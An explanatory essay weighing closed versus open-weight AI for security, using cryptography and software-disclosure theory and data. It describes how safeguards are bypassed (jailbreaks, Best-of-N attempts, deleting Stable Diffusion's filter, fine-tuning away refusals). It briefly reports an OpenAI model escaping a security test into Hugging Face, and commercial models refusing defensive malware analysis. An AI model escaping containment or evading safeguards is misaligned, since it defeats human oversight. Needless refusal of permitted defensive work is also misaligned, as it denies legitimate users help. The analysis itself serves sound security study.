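# Whether closed AI systems deter bad actors or concentrate the ability to find and fix their flaws

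## What a closed AI system is and what the dispute is about

A modern AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, which determine how it behaves. During training, a computer adjusts billions of these weights until the model gives usable answers to questions. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. In a closed system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, the developer keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through the developer's service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

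Developers have commercial reasons for keeping a model closed, but they also cite public safety. They say closure keeps dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them and lets the developer repair flaws. A flaw here means a weakness that allows misuse, attack or unintended behaviour; in ordinary software it is called a vulnerability. Critics answer that determined attackers get past the restrictions anyway or use other systems, while people outside the company lose the ability to find flaws and check the repairs.

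*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many open-weight releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Many people still call open-weight models "open source", which overstates how open they are. The missing data and code hardly matter for misuse, since the weights are enough to run and change the model. They matter more for scrutiny, because access to the training data may help to explain a model's outputs, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

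### One request to a closed model

Suppose someone asks a closed model to write a program that tries stolen passwords on a company's login page. The request comes from an account, which ties it to an email address, often a payment card, and a history of earlier requests. A filter, typically a smaller model, reads the request and may block it. If the request passes, it goes to the main model, which runs on the developer's machines and may refuse, because developers train their models to turn down certain requests. Another filter checks the answer before the user sees it. The service also logs the exchange, so staff or monitoring software can spot a pattern across requests that each look harmless.

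The system's safeguards are its refusal training, filters, monitoring and account rules. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets the model to do what the safeguards should prevent. When the developer learns of a jailbreak, it can write a patch, a change that removes or blocks the known flaw. The developer applies the patch on its own servers, so every later request goes to the patched version.

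A request to a downloaded model requires no account and leaves no log, and the user decides whether to run a filter. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) report in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that deleting a single line of code removes the safety filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion. A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but users can undo it by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples they choose. The developer may publish a patched version later, but someone who wants the harmful behaviour has good reason not to install it.

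Developers also have options between these two arrangements. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places them on a scale from fully closed to fully open. DeepMind kept its Chinchilla model entirely private. OpenAI and Anthropic offered GPT-4 and Claude 2 through a service. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers case by case, then let anyone download Llama 2 under a licence with some restrictions. GPT-J's release included its code, data and documentation as well as its weights. Some intermediate releases became more open than their developers intended. Somebody leaked the LLaMA weights about a week after Meta began sharing them, and the Stable Diffusion weights leaked 12 days into a period when its maker meant to offer only a hosted version.

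"Closed" also covers three practices that a developer can adopt separately. It can withhold the weights, hide how its safeguards work (for instance, what the filters look for and what gets an account suspended), or limit who may use the system. The strict form of this last practice is a restricted release, in which only approved organisations or people can use the model. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Project Glasswing works this way, giving vetted organisations early use of its models, but not the weights, to find and fix security flaws.

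A company could publish a full account of its filters and still keep its weights private, or sell access to anyone who pays without explaining how the system works. So an argument against one practice doesn't necessarily apply to the others. If secret filters turn out to be brittle, that is a reason to let people examine filters, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should publish weights. Similarly, the danger of releasing weights is not a reason to bar independent researchers from testing the service.

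### Kerckhoffs's principle and the missing key

Much of the criticism of closed AI relies on a rule from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. Only the key, a short piece of information that the correspondents can remember and change at will, stays secret. An army that loses a cipher machine can then pick a new key, whereas it would have to design another machine if its safety depended on nobody knowing how the first one worked. The mathematician Claude Shannon later made the same assumption, that "the enemy knows the system being used."

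The opposite practice, relying on a hidden design as the main protection, is called "security through obscurity" or "security by obscurity". *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025), which compares the transparency debates in computer security and AI, acknowledges that hiding a design helps a little, since an attacker must first work out what they are attacking. But relying on secrecy causes problems, and secrecy does gradual damage when few people examine a design and report its flaws.

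In a closed AI system, the keys are the passwords and cryptographic credentials that control the servers, and the weights are what they protect. A developer can easily replace a stolen key so that it no longer works, but a stolen copy of the weights keeps working whatever the developer does next. Training a new model is also expensive. Seger and colleagues put the computing cost for a leading model in 2023 at $10 million to $100 million. RAND, a research institute, calls the weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation and warns that a thief would gain "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". A developer meets Kerckhoffs's standard here if the weights stay secure even against an attacker who knows how they are protected. Controlled access to weights therefore differs from a hidden design, because a company can publish how it builds its model and stores the weights without releasing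 the weights themselves.

Keeping the weights secret does not in itself prevent misuse through the service, because the misuser never needs them. An account password is a kind of key, but it keeps out hardly anyone when anyone can sign up. The filters and refusal training must then sort requests by their content, and legitimate users hold no secret that misusers lack. If the sorting works only while attackers do not know how it is done, it is fair to say that the system relies on obscurity. A restricted release brings back a key, because users must prove who they are, and the system can then be less strict about what they request.

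The analogy is imperfect in two ways. In ordinary security, engineers can usually separate a system's design from the private data inside it. With AI, as *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* explains, the training data is bound up with how the model behaves, and the untrained model offers too little to analyse. The weights are therefore both the asset developers want to protect and the most complete description of the system, so keeping them from thieves also keeps them from inspectors. The second difference supports the developers' case for secrecy. People who know what a filter measures can write requests that score well on it, so disclosure may make the filter less effective. The same paper finds no good counterpart to this in security research.

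Kerckhoffs's principle does not require anyone to publish anything. Petitcolas, who put Kerckhoffs's article online, notes that designers need only treat the method as public while they create it. Critics sometimes read more into the principle. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) argues that language models violate it unless an organisation builds them in-house and fully understands them, since good security allows no black boxes. But models are black boxes partly because even their developers do not fully understand them, and publication alone would not change that. Red Hat, a company whose business is open-source software, makes a different mistake when it moves from the maxim about obscurity to the danger of a few closed providers controlling access. That danger may well be real, but it concerns who has access, so a maxim about hidden designs does not support it.

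### GPT-2 and the language of disclosure

Arguing about AI in terms of software security became common in February 2019. OpenAI had trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on the text of 8 million web pages. It announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model, the dataset and the training code, and release only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the model for misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. OpenAI called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

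The phrase "responsible disclosure" came from computer security, where a researcher who finds a vulnerability tells the software's maker first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. The practice is now usually called coordinated disclosure. OpenAI adapted it for GPT-2 in 2019 through a staged release, putting out smaller models before larger ones so that people had time to study each. It released a model with 345 million weights in May, while giving selected partners larger ones, and published the full model in November.

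The borrowed term fitted badly because in software the secret is a flaw in a product, which the maker patches during the delay, whereas OpenAI was holding back the product itself. Platforms, newspapers and readers needed to prepare, but no one could issue a patch. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how both sides of the GPT-2 argument borrowed concepts from vulnerability disclosure, and warns that the conclusions might not apply to AI. A software patch is often ready within weeks and resolves the problem completely, though users still face a patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible and reaching them. There may be no such fix for convincing machine-written text, and Shevlane and Dafoe judged that the security benefits of openness are probably weaker in AI than in software.

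OpenAI's critics used the same vocabulary to reach the opposite conclusion. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, calculated the cost of copying the model. GPT-2 was about ten times the size of its predecessor, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. He estimated that GPT-2 would need 80 processors for a month, or about $50,000 in rented computing, and doubled the figure to allow for trial and error. He gave OpenAI credit for the delay, comparing a sudden release to a zero-day, an attack through a flaw that nobody has had time to prepare for. But a cost of $100,000 stops small organisations that might build defences, but not a foreign government that wants to sway an election, which was the misuse he thought most likely. He said he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

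Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington was more certain. His team had built Grover, a model that both wrote fake news and detected it, and the largest version cost $35,000 to train. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019), he argued that a serious adversary would train a larger model rather than use Grover, and that researchers needed the weights to build detectors. Even so, the team at first gave the largest model only to researchers who applied, and had shared it with more than 30 groups by the time he wrote. Zellers called this vetting far from ideal. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University rebuilt OpenAI's 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 and published their version before OpenAI released its own. They argued in *OpenGPT-2* that delaying a release protects people only while the model is hard to replicate. The EFF, a digital-rights group, objected instead that OpenAI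 was hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them.

When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far and acknowledged that motivated actors could replicate such models without any release. It had also found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next size down, with scores of 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10 in a survey of readers by Cornell University researchers. The episode is weak evidence for either side, because nine months without strong evidence of misuse could mean that the delay worked or that the model was too clumsy to be worth abusing, which was roughly Zellers's view of all such models at the time.

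### The two positions, and the people they are about

The fullest case for withholding weights is still the one Elizabeth Seger and her colleagues made in 2023. They grant that open-sourcing has done more good than harm for most software and most AI, but argue that some highly capable models are safer closed. Closed systems suffer jailbreaks too, but their developers can watch for misuse, cut off users and change the safeguards, whereas a published model has "no 'undo' function". Fixes in AI are also slow to find and often incomplete, so letting many people examine the weights may reveal more flaws than anyone can repair. For outside scrutiny, Seger and her colleagues would give auditors and researchers special access.

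Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and now runs Anthropic, added an argument from biology in Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights. He worries that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years. If so, defenders would fall behind even if they had the same model as attackers. He does not advocate banning open-weight models, but asks for safety tests on all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

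This argument faces a dilemma that Zellers posed in 2019. Access loose enough to be useful for research will probably fail to stop misuse, while access tight enough to stop misuse will hamper the people building defences. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, supports the first half in Hall, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (2026). He argues that because capable open-weight models are already spreading, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious actors elsewhere. He also objects to leaving the strongest systems with a few companies. The open letter that Microsoft (2026) published in July addresses the second half. Its signatories acknowledge that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they argue that defenders need models comparable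 to those attackers use. The signatories, as listed in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), include OpenAI. OpenAI keeps its own most powerful models closed, so opposing restrictions on open weights evidently does not commit a company to releasing its best models.

The security engineer Ross Anderson showed that, under idealised assumptions, opening a system helps attackers and defenders equally, so general principles about openness will not settle the dispute. Much of the disagreement comes from picturing different kinds of misuser. The filters that Seger and colleagues want to preserve work best on casual misusers, who would misuse a system if it were easy but will not put much skill, time or money into it. Zellers and Howard had in mind determined attackers, such as criminal groups and states, who will put in all three. How long closure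 can hold back determined attackers depends partly on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. An imperfect barrier is still worth having if casual misusers do most of the harm, but if determined attackers do, it has to be judged by what they can get without crossing it.

Outside testers look for flaws to get them fixed, but don't work for the developer. Their requests can look exactly like an attacker's, which complicates the dispute. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hall reports that Hugging Face first turned to commercial American models to investigate, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Some providers make exceptions for defensive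 work, but Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, told Hall that such access is much harder to get for academics who study how attacks work.

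## Who gains when a system is opened, in two theoretical models

Outside testers and attackers look for the same flaws, so making a system easier to search helps both. Ross Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* shows by calculation why the two effects cancel under ideal conditions. Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 framework is a set of questions rather than a calculation, and under it the effects are less evenly balanced for AI. Anderson deals with flaws in a system that somebody wants to protect, such as a bank's software or a chatbot's filters, while Shevlane and Dafoe also include the harm people do by using what is published, which may not require finding a flaw.

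In Anderson's model, "open" and "closed" systems differ only in how hard it is to find and fix a flaw. The difficulty can be legal as well as technical, since a law against reporting defects may have much the same effect as tamper-proof hardware. His result is therefore relevant to secret filters and rules that keep testers out, as well as to secret weights.

### Why the two effects can cancel

Large programs become more reliable as people test them, but progress slows because testers find the obvious flaws first. A flaw that takes ten minutes to find on average is found almost at once. After a million hours of testing, most of the remaining flaws would each take roughly a million hours or more to find. Brady, Anderson and Ball worked out the mathematics of this slowdown in *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, and Anderson repeats it in an appendix.

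Let N be the number of flaws left, t the hours of searching so far, and R the number of flaws searchers find per hour. Suppose the developer fixes every flaw as soon as somebody finds it, so that N falls by R each hour. In the sum N + Rt, the fall in N cancels the R per hour added by the growth of t. R itself drops as the easy flaws disappear, so the sum can only fall. It started at the original number of flaws, so Rt can never exceed that number. If K is the highest value that Rt reaches, then R is never more than K/t.

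That bound is strict. Anderson then argues, more loosely, that Rt stays close to K for most of a large system's life, which gives R ≈ K/t. The approximation holds once testers have run many more tests than there were flaws, but long before they have tried every possible input. It corresponds to a mix in which roughly as many flaws take 100 to 1,000 hours to find as take 1,000 to 10,000. If K is 50, each of these ranges starts with about 115 flaws.

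Brady and colleagues say this mix agrees well with measurements of commercial software, including the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. But *The Mathematics of Obscurity*, by Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch, cites a comparison by Alhazmi and Malaiya, who fitted several models to data from real systems and found that Anderson's matched worst.

Now suppose that closing the system makes every flaw λ times harder for everyone to find. After t hours, testers have made only as much progress as they would have made in t/λ hours with full access. More flaws therefore remain, and someone with full access would find them at a rate of λK/t. But attackers also lack full access and work λ times more slowly, so they find flaws at a rate of K/t, the same rate as if the system had always been open.

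Suppose K = 50, the system has had 10,000 hours of testing, and λ = 4, which is within the range of 3 to 5 that Anderson cites for mature software. If the system is open to everyone, an attacker finds 50/10,000 flaws per hour, or one every 200 hours. If it is closed to everyone, the testing is only as effective as 2,500 hours with full access. An attacker with full access would then find a flaw in 50 hours, but an attacker without it takes four times as long, which is again 200 hours. If only the defenders have full access, their testing counts for the full 10,000 hours, and an attacker needs 800 hours to find a flaw.

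Developers who keep their models closed are counting on something like the 800-hour case, because only their staff can inspect the weights and filters. But the comparison assumes 10,000 hours of testing whether the system is open or closed, and an open system may attract many more.

### When outside testers leave

Anderson's assumptions imply a limit on how much outside testing a developer can lose before closure backfires, though he does not calculate it. Suppose insiders test for I hours with full access, and outsiders would test for O hours if the system were open. An attacker on the open system needs (I + O)/K hours to find a flaw. If closure drives all the outsiders away, only the insiders' hours count, but the attacker is λ times slower and so needs λI/K hours. Closure therefore helps only if λI is larger than I + O, which means O is less than (λ − 1)I. With λ = 4, closure lets the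 attacker find a flaw sooner if outsiders would have tested for more than three times as many hours as insiders.

The outsiders may instead keep testing through the developer's service. Each of their hours then counts for 1/λ of an hour with full access, and the attacker needs (λI + O)/K, which is always longer than on the open system because λ is greater than one. The table uses the same K and λ as before, with 10,000 inside hours and 90,000 outside hours. The last column is for an attacker who has obtained the insiders' access, for example by stealing the weights.

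| Arrangement | Testing, in full-access hours | Hours an ordinary attacker needs | Hours an attacker with stolen access needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to everyone | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 (nothing to steal) |
| Closed, outside testers leave | 10,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Closed, outside testers use the service | 32,500 | 2,600 | 650 |

In this example, losing all the outside testers outweighs the advantage of secrecy. But closing the system is still better than opening it if more than two thirds of the outside testing hours continue through the service. Account bans and legal threats could push testing below that level, and payments for reported flaws could increase testing.

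Closing a system also helps less when outsiders do a very large amount of testing. With 990,000 outside hours instead of 90,000, the attacker needs 20,000 hours on the open system and 20,600 on the closed one, a difference of only 3%. Anderson makes a similar point about commercial software. Dozens of employees may test a product with the source code for months, but tens of thousands of outside users then try it without the code, and their combined testing soon far outweighs the employees', even if λ is as high as 100.

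In the last column, the closed system that few people have tested is the weakest of the three once its secrecy fails, which illustrates Kerckhoffs's worry numerically.

### How well the assumptions fit AI models

These results hold only if there are many independent flaws, searchers look at random, and the developer fixes each flaw promptly. They also depend on λ being the same for every flaw. The range of 3 to 5 comes from ordinary software, and the figure for a language model could be quite different.

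Language models probably have enough flaws for Anderson's statistical model to apply. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines an attack called Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker makes repeated attempts at the same harmful request. If every request had the same chance of getting through on each attempt, the share still blocked would shrink exponentially. Researchers instead saw something closer to a power law, the family of curves that includes K/t. The negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts. A mixture of easy and hard requests can produce such a curve, for the same reason that a mixture of easy and hard flaws produces the curve in Anderson's model. This supports his model only indirectly, because nobody repaired any flaws between attempts.

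The assumption that flaws are independent is harder to defend. Repeated attempts work on many different requests, so a person who learns the method can find many related jailbreaks. When flaws are related, an average over thousands of independent ones is a poor guide to how attackers or defenders will fare. Anderson gives the example of the special cryptographic processors that banks use to protect cash machine PINs. For some 20 years, few people outside the payment industry paid them any attention. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, and others soon followed, leaving the technology largely ineffective. Related flaws can also help the defence, when one repair removes all of them. Anderson's example is the stack overflow, a common programming error that compilers and processors can be changed to block.

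Testers also do not search at random. Brady and colleagues show that if a team runs all its tests on one tenth of a uniform program, that tenth becomes as reliable as if the team had run ten times as many tests across the whole, while the rest stays as it was. This helps to explain why software that seems solid after long testing by one person often fails quickly when somebody else tries it. Testers also differ in motivation, and Anderson notes that evaluators paid by the vendor often find far less than hostile outsiders do. When Sky-TV encrypted the channel that carried *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, students in Germany could no longer watch it legally, so they worked hard to break the encryption. An hour of outside testing may therefore find more flaws than an hour of inside testing, in which case closure backfires sooner than the formula implies. The effect is likely to be large for language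 models, since people can phrase a harmful request in endless ways and a company's staff will think of only some of them.

The least realistic assumption is that developers fix flaws promptly. According to Anderson, IBM used to fix a mainframe bug the eighth time somebody reported it. If a developer's repairs succeed only some of the time, testing adds correspondingly less security. Brady and colleagues mention a proposed correction of 85%, which would cut the attacker's 200 hours to 170. A success rate of 10% would cut them to 20. The open and closed systems are still equally secure if they have the same success rate, but their rates may differ. If outsiders report more flaws than anyone can repair, as Seger and her colleagues feared, the extra reports add little security.

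Outsiders can also raise the repair rate. Anderson's team repeatedly saw vendors keep quiet about flaws until publicity forced them to act. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, his first version of the theorem, he recalls giving one vendor nine months' notice before publication. The company spent all nine months arguing about which department was to blame. A threat to publish does not always work, but Anderson thinks little may get done without one.

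Brady and colleagues found that when a program combines well-tested components with new code, the new code accounts for most of the failures. A newly trained model is largely new code in this sense, so its developer may learn little about it from earlier testing.

The theorem does not apply to people who misuse their own downloaded copy of a model. Once they have removed its refusal training, the hours testers spent looking for jailbreaks make little difference to them.

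### A million rare flaws

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* gives an example that favours attackers. In it, a product has a million flaws, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average, so somebody who searches for 1,000 hours can expect to find one. The attacker is an IRA member with a day job who manages 1,000 hours a year. The British Army's security officer has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, and benefits from 10 million hours of testing a year.

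After a year the attacker has found one flaw. Anderson says the officer has found 100,000 and has a 10% chance of having found the attacker's. By Anderson's own figures the officer is even worse off, with 10,000 flaws found and a 1% chance, since 10 million hours is 1% of a billion.

Under these conditions, the officer's enormous testing effort removes only 1% of the flaws and lengthens the attacker's search from 1,000 hours to about 1,010. Making every flaw four times harder to find would lengthen the search to roughly 4,000 hours, even without outside testers. The (λ − 1) condition fails here because it assumes the K/t pattern, in which testing noticeably depletes the flaws.

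So the value of outside testers depends heavily on how quickly they run out of flaws to find. If the supply is practically inexhaustible, secrecy helps more than extra testing while the secrecy lasts. But driving testers away may do more harm than secrecy does good if they could eventually find all the flaws. Anderson interprets Eric Rescorla's data on software as showing that flaws run out very slowly, if at all.

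Anderson describes several possibilities that could help the defence. Perhaps only 1% of the flaws threaten security, though the attacker could then recruit 100 helpers and still use far fewer resources than the defence. One fix might remove a large number of flaws. Or engineers could make the part that has to be secure small enough for testers to find all its flaws. A filter placed in front of a language model partly fits the last two possibilities, because it can block many jailbreaks at once and is usually much smaller than the model. But testing the filter is still a large task if it must judge the meaning of any text a user might write.

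### A race for each flaw

Härtig and colleagues object that Anderson treats attackers and defenders as passive observers of software that fails at random. In their own model the two groups race to find each flaw. Time passes in steps, which they compare to days. On each day every attacker has a small chance p of finding a given flaw, so a group of *a* attackers has a combined chance P = 1 − (1 − p)^a. The defenders have a combined chance Q, calculated in the same way. If both groups find the flaw on the same day, the attackers win, since they can use a crude exploit immediately while the defenders have to test a fix and distribute it. The defenders' chance of winning the race is

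Q(1 − P) / (Q(1 − P) + P).

Even if there are so many defenders that Q reaches 1, their chance of winning the race for a single flaw is only 1 − P. They must win the race for every flaw, so with e flaws their overall chance is at most (1 − P)^e.

In one of their examples, an open program has a million lines of code, 15 security flaws and 500 attackers. Each attacker or defender has a 0.005% chance per day of finding a particular flaw, which gives the attackers a combined chance of about 2.5% per flaw per day. However many defenders there are, their chance of finding every flaw first is at most 69%. Adding defenders also brings diminishing returns, since doubling them from 20,000 to 40,000 raises that chance only from 55% to 65%.

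With a daily chance of 0.001% for each defender, an open project would need about 124,000 defenders to have a 90% chance of winning every race. A closed project, in which each attacker is five times less effective, would need about 15,300. Opening the code would have to attract about eight times as many defenders to give the same chance of winning. Härtig and colleagues conclude that obscurity can deter attackers effectively, though they value open source for other reasons, such as research and independent audits.

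The ceiling is the chance that the attackers find none of the flaws on the first day, so it depends on the model's steps being a day long. If the steps were hours, the attackers' chance per step would be far smaller and the ceiling would rise towards 100%. It makes more sense to read the result as one about delay, where the length of a step represents the time a fix takes to reach users. If attackers win whenever they find a flaw within the first seven days, the ceiling in the 15-flaw example drops from 69% to about 7%. A developer that repairs its own servers quickly could gain more from its speed than from secrecy.

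Much of the disagreement with Anderson comes from different assumptions about who loses access. In Anderson's model, the effects of closure cancel out only if it hinders everyone equally. Härtig and colleagues assume that closure takes the source code away from attackers but not from the company's staff, the arrangement that gave 800 hours in the earlier example. They also count everyone outside a closed project as an attacker or a bystander, so their comparison leaves out the outside testers whose work raised the attacker's time to 2,600 hours.

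### Secrets that attackers can learn

Both calculations treat closure as a lasting handicap for attackers. In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2001) examines how long such a handicap lasts. He compares a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves, which may well catch the first trespasser but is useless once people know where it is. The value of secrecy depends on whether attackers can try repeatedly, whether they learn from each attempt, and whether they tell one another.

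Packaged software does badly on all three counts. Swire imagines a program with twelve possible routes of attack, eleven of which make it freeze permanently. A person with only one copy would be unwise to try, but a hacker with many copies can try the routes until one works and then post the answer online, as video game players do for difficult levels. In Anderson's terms, λ shrinks towards 1 as the secret spreads.

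Swire later turned this into a more general model. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* explains that he sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. In this model, disclosing military secrets helps attackers a lot and defenders very little, while open-source advocates assume the reverse. The other two categories are information sharing, where both sides gain substantially, and the public domain, where neither does. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) points out that the model ranks these effects only as high or low, so it cannot settle a close case. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) describes the work as a way of asking how far Kerckhoffs's assumption applies outside cryptography.

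A chatbot that anyone can sign up for resembles packaged software more than a military base. When a filter blocks a request, the user learns something about the filter, can easily try again, and can share whatever gets through. Swire contrasts the pit with a hidden camera, which attackers may pass many times without discovering it. Monitoring a chatbot is like the camera, because a user who gets an answer may not know that the exchange has marked the account for review. Swire's reasoning therefore supports secrecy about what triggers a review more than secrecy about what a filter blocks. A developer can also change its filters from time to time, which Swire would call digging new pits, and can suspend accounts to make repeated attempts harder.

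### When people misuse the published thing itself

A hidden filter protects a system from its users, whereas withholding a model's weights is meant to protect other people from whoever would download them. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework is more useful for assessing this second kind of secrecy than a count of testing hours. They first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, through their own research or from one another, and then whether attackers could use it. An unskilled person can do little with a general description of a method, but a ready-to-run program may contain everything they need.

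The people who gain most from publication are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Who falls in the zone depends on what is published. A scientific insight matters most to skilled groups that would otherwise have narrowly failed to discover it. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could rewrite it from the paper. Model weights are especially useful to those who cannot afford to train a model.

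Determined attackers therefore differ in how much they could gain from a release. A criminal gang with good programmers but no money for a large training run could gain a great deal from published weights, while a state with its own AI laboratory might gain little. For this reason, Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a release only by its effect on the most capable attackers.

Researchers often defend publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a reasonable answer to colleagues who each use the others as an excuse, but it is much less convincing when some developers will not follow the rule, as Stoica describes with open-weight models from abroad.

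To judge how much publication helps defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the defenders already knew of the problem, how many people would work on it after publication, whether an effective fix exists, and what it would take to spread that fix. Software fixes usually spread easily because many programs update themselves. Fixes for locks are harder to spread. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems one building at a time. Publication helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, because the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

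Shevlane and Dafoe expect openness to protect less in AI than in software because AI misuse often exploits the way people deal with one another. Criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is useful and which nobody can patch. Automatic detection might help, but Grover's developers found that after a detector had filtered the model's fake articles, the ones that got past it were harder to detect unless the detector was retrained on many of them. A detector for fake voices might also have to listen to private calls, and it would sometimes raise false alarms.

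Some defenders would also gain little from publication because they already have the expertise. Facebook, for example, employs many AI researchers and would probably reach the relevant insight before most attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security "in a significant fraction of cases". They leave out other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and public oversight, so even a finding that publication harms security overall would not settle whether to publish.

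Their conclusion depends on the kind of misuse. They wrote in 2020, and their main examples included fake text and voices. If an attacker uses a model to find flaws in ordinary software, engineers can patch those flaws, and defenders with the same model can look for them first. This makes the case for open weights stronger than it is with faked telephone calls. The case would be weaker for a model that helped someone design a biological virus, which is Amodei's example.

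Who gains also changes when someone publishes a flaw in a closed system rather than the system's weights. Attackers may well find a jailbreak on their own, and any fix the developer makes applies to the whole service at once. Both conditions favour publishing the flaw, at least after the developer has had time to respond. A person could therefore agree with Shevlane and Dafoe about the danger of releasing weights and still want outsiders to test closed models and publish what they find.

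## What software security learned from publishing flaws

Anderson proved that opening an ideal system helps attackers and defenders equally, so data must show which side openness helps more in practice. Software security has more than 20 years of such data, but people who argue about it often conflate three kinds of secrecy. A company can hide how its product works, keep quiet about a flaw it knows of, or withhold news of a flaw only until a fix is ready. Open-source developers hide nothing about their product's design, but they often keep a newly reported flaw private while they write the patch.

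### From private reports to deadlines

In 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The US government responded by funding the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. Anyone who found a flaw could tell CERT, which told the vendor and warned the public once there was a fix. Vendors could therefore ignore reports with little publicity, and many did. Frustrated researchers turned to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, founded in 1993, where they gave the details to everyone at once, sometimes with working attack code. They called this full disclosure and argued that embarrassment would make vendors act. Critics replied that it left users defenceless until a fix was available.

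Some companies went to court instead. In February 2003 Citibank obtained an injunction against reports of flaws in cash-machine systems that Anderson and two colleagues had described in expert testimony at a trial. The three published their attacks in the days before the hearing on the injunction, and people downloaded their technical report more than 110,000 times.

Deadlines became the usual compromise. From 2000, CERT published flaws 45 days after the first report whether or not the vendor had a patch. Companies also began to pay "bug bounties" for private reports. Netscape offered them in 1995, and they became much more common after Google introduced them for its Chrome browser in 2010.

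Project Zero, a Google team that has looked for flaws in Google's and other companies' products since 2014, sets the best-known deadline today. It gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If a fix comes out in that time, the team generally waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can install the update. Project Zero reported 376 flaws under the 90-day deadline from 2019 to 2021, and by early 2022 vendors had fixed 351 of them, or 93%. The average time vendors took to fix a flaw fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. There was no comparison group without a deadline, so vendors might have fixed many of these flaws anyway. Few outside testers have Google's influence over vendors, so the same deadline may work less well for them.

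### Whether flaws run out

Finding and fixing flaws protects users only if it leaves attackers noticeably fewer to find. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, tried to measure this effect. He used ICAT, a US government index of published vulnerabilities, and looked up the release date of the earliest version each flaw affected. If testers were substantially reducing the number of flaws left, the rate of discovery in each release should have fallen as it aged.

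He examined two open-source releases, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and two closed ones, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. People had found between 39 and 111 flaws in each, and none showed a reliable decline in the rate of discovery. He then grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, and only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

Finally, Rescorla pooled all 1,391 flaws he could date. He knew this would exaggerate any decline, because programs released during the study could not yet have old flaws. Even so, his fitted curve implies that finding half of the flaws takes about 2.8 years. (He gives 2.5 years in one passage and 3.5 in another.) Severe flaws ran out slightly more slowly than the rest.

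Rescorla claimed only that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which he thought troubling given how much effort people were putting into the search. The rate may have declined without his detecting it, especially with so few flaws per product and an index he described as in quite bad shape.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter used better records and got a different answer. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority, and dated each flaw from the project's history of code changes. Between May 1998 and November 2005 people reported 140 vulnerabilities, and 87 of them had been in the code since before the study began. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Even so, half of the original flaws that people reported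 took more than 2.6 years to find. Ozment and Schechter estimated that about a third of the original flaws remained undiscovered after seven and a half years.

They tried seven statistical models on the data, and only Musa's logarithmic model passed their tests of fit and prediction. Under that model, the rate of discovery eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, the same slow decline that Anderson assumed. This gives his model some support, although it came last in Alhazmi and Malaiya's comparison.

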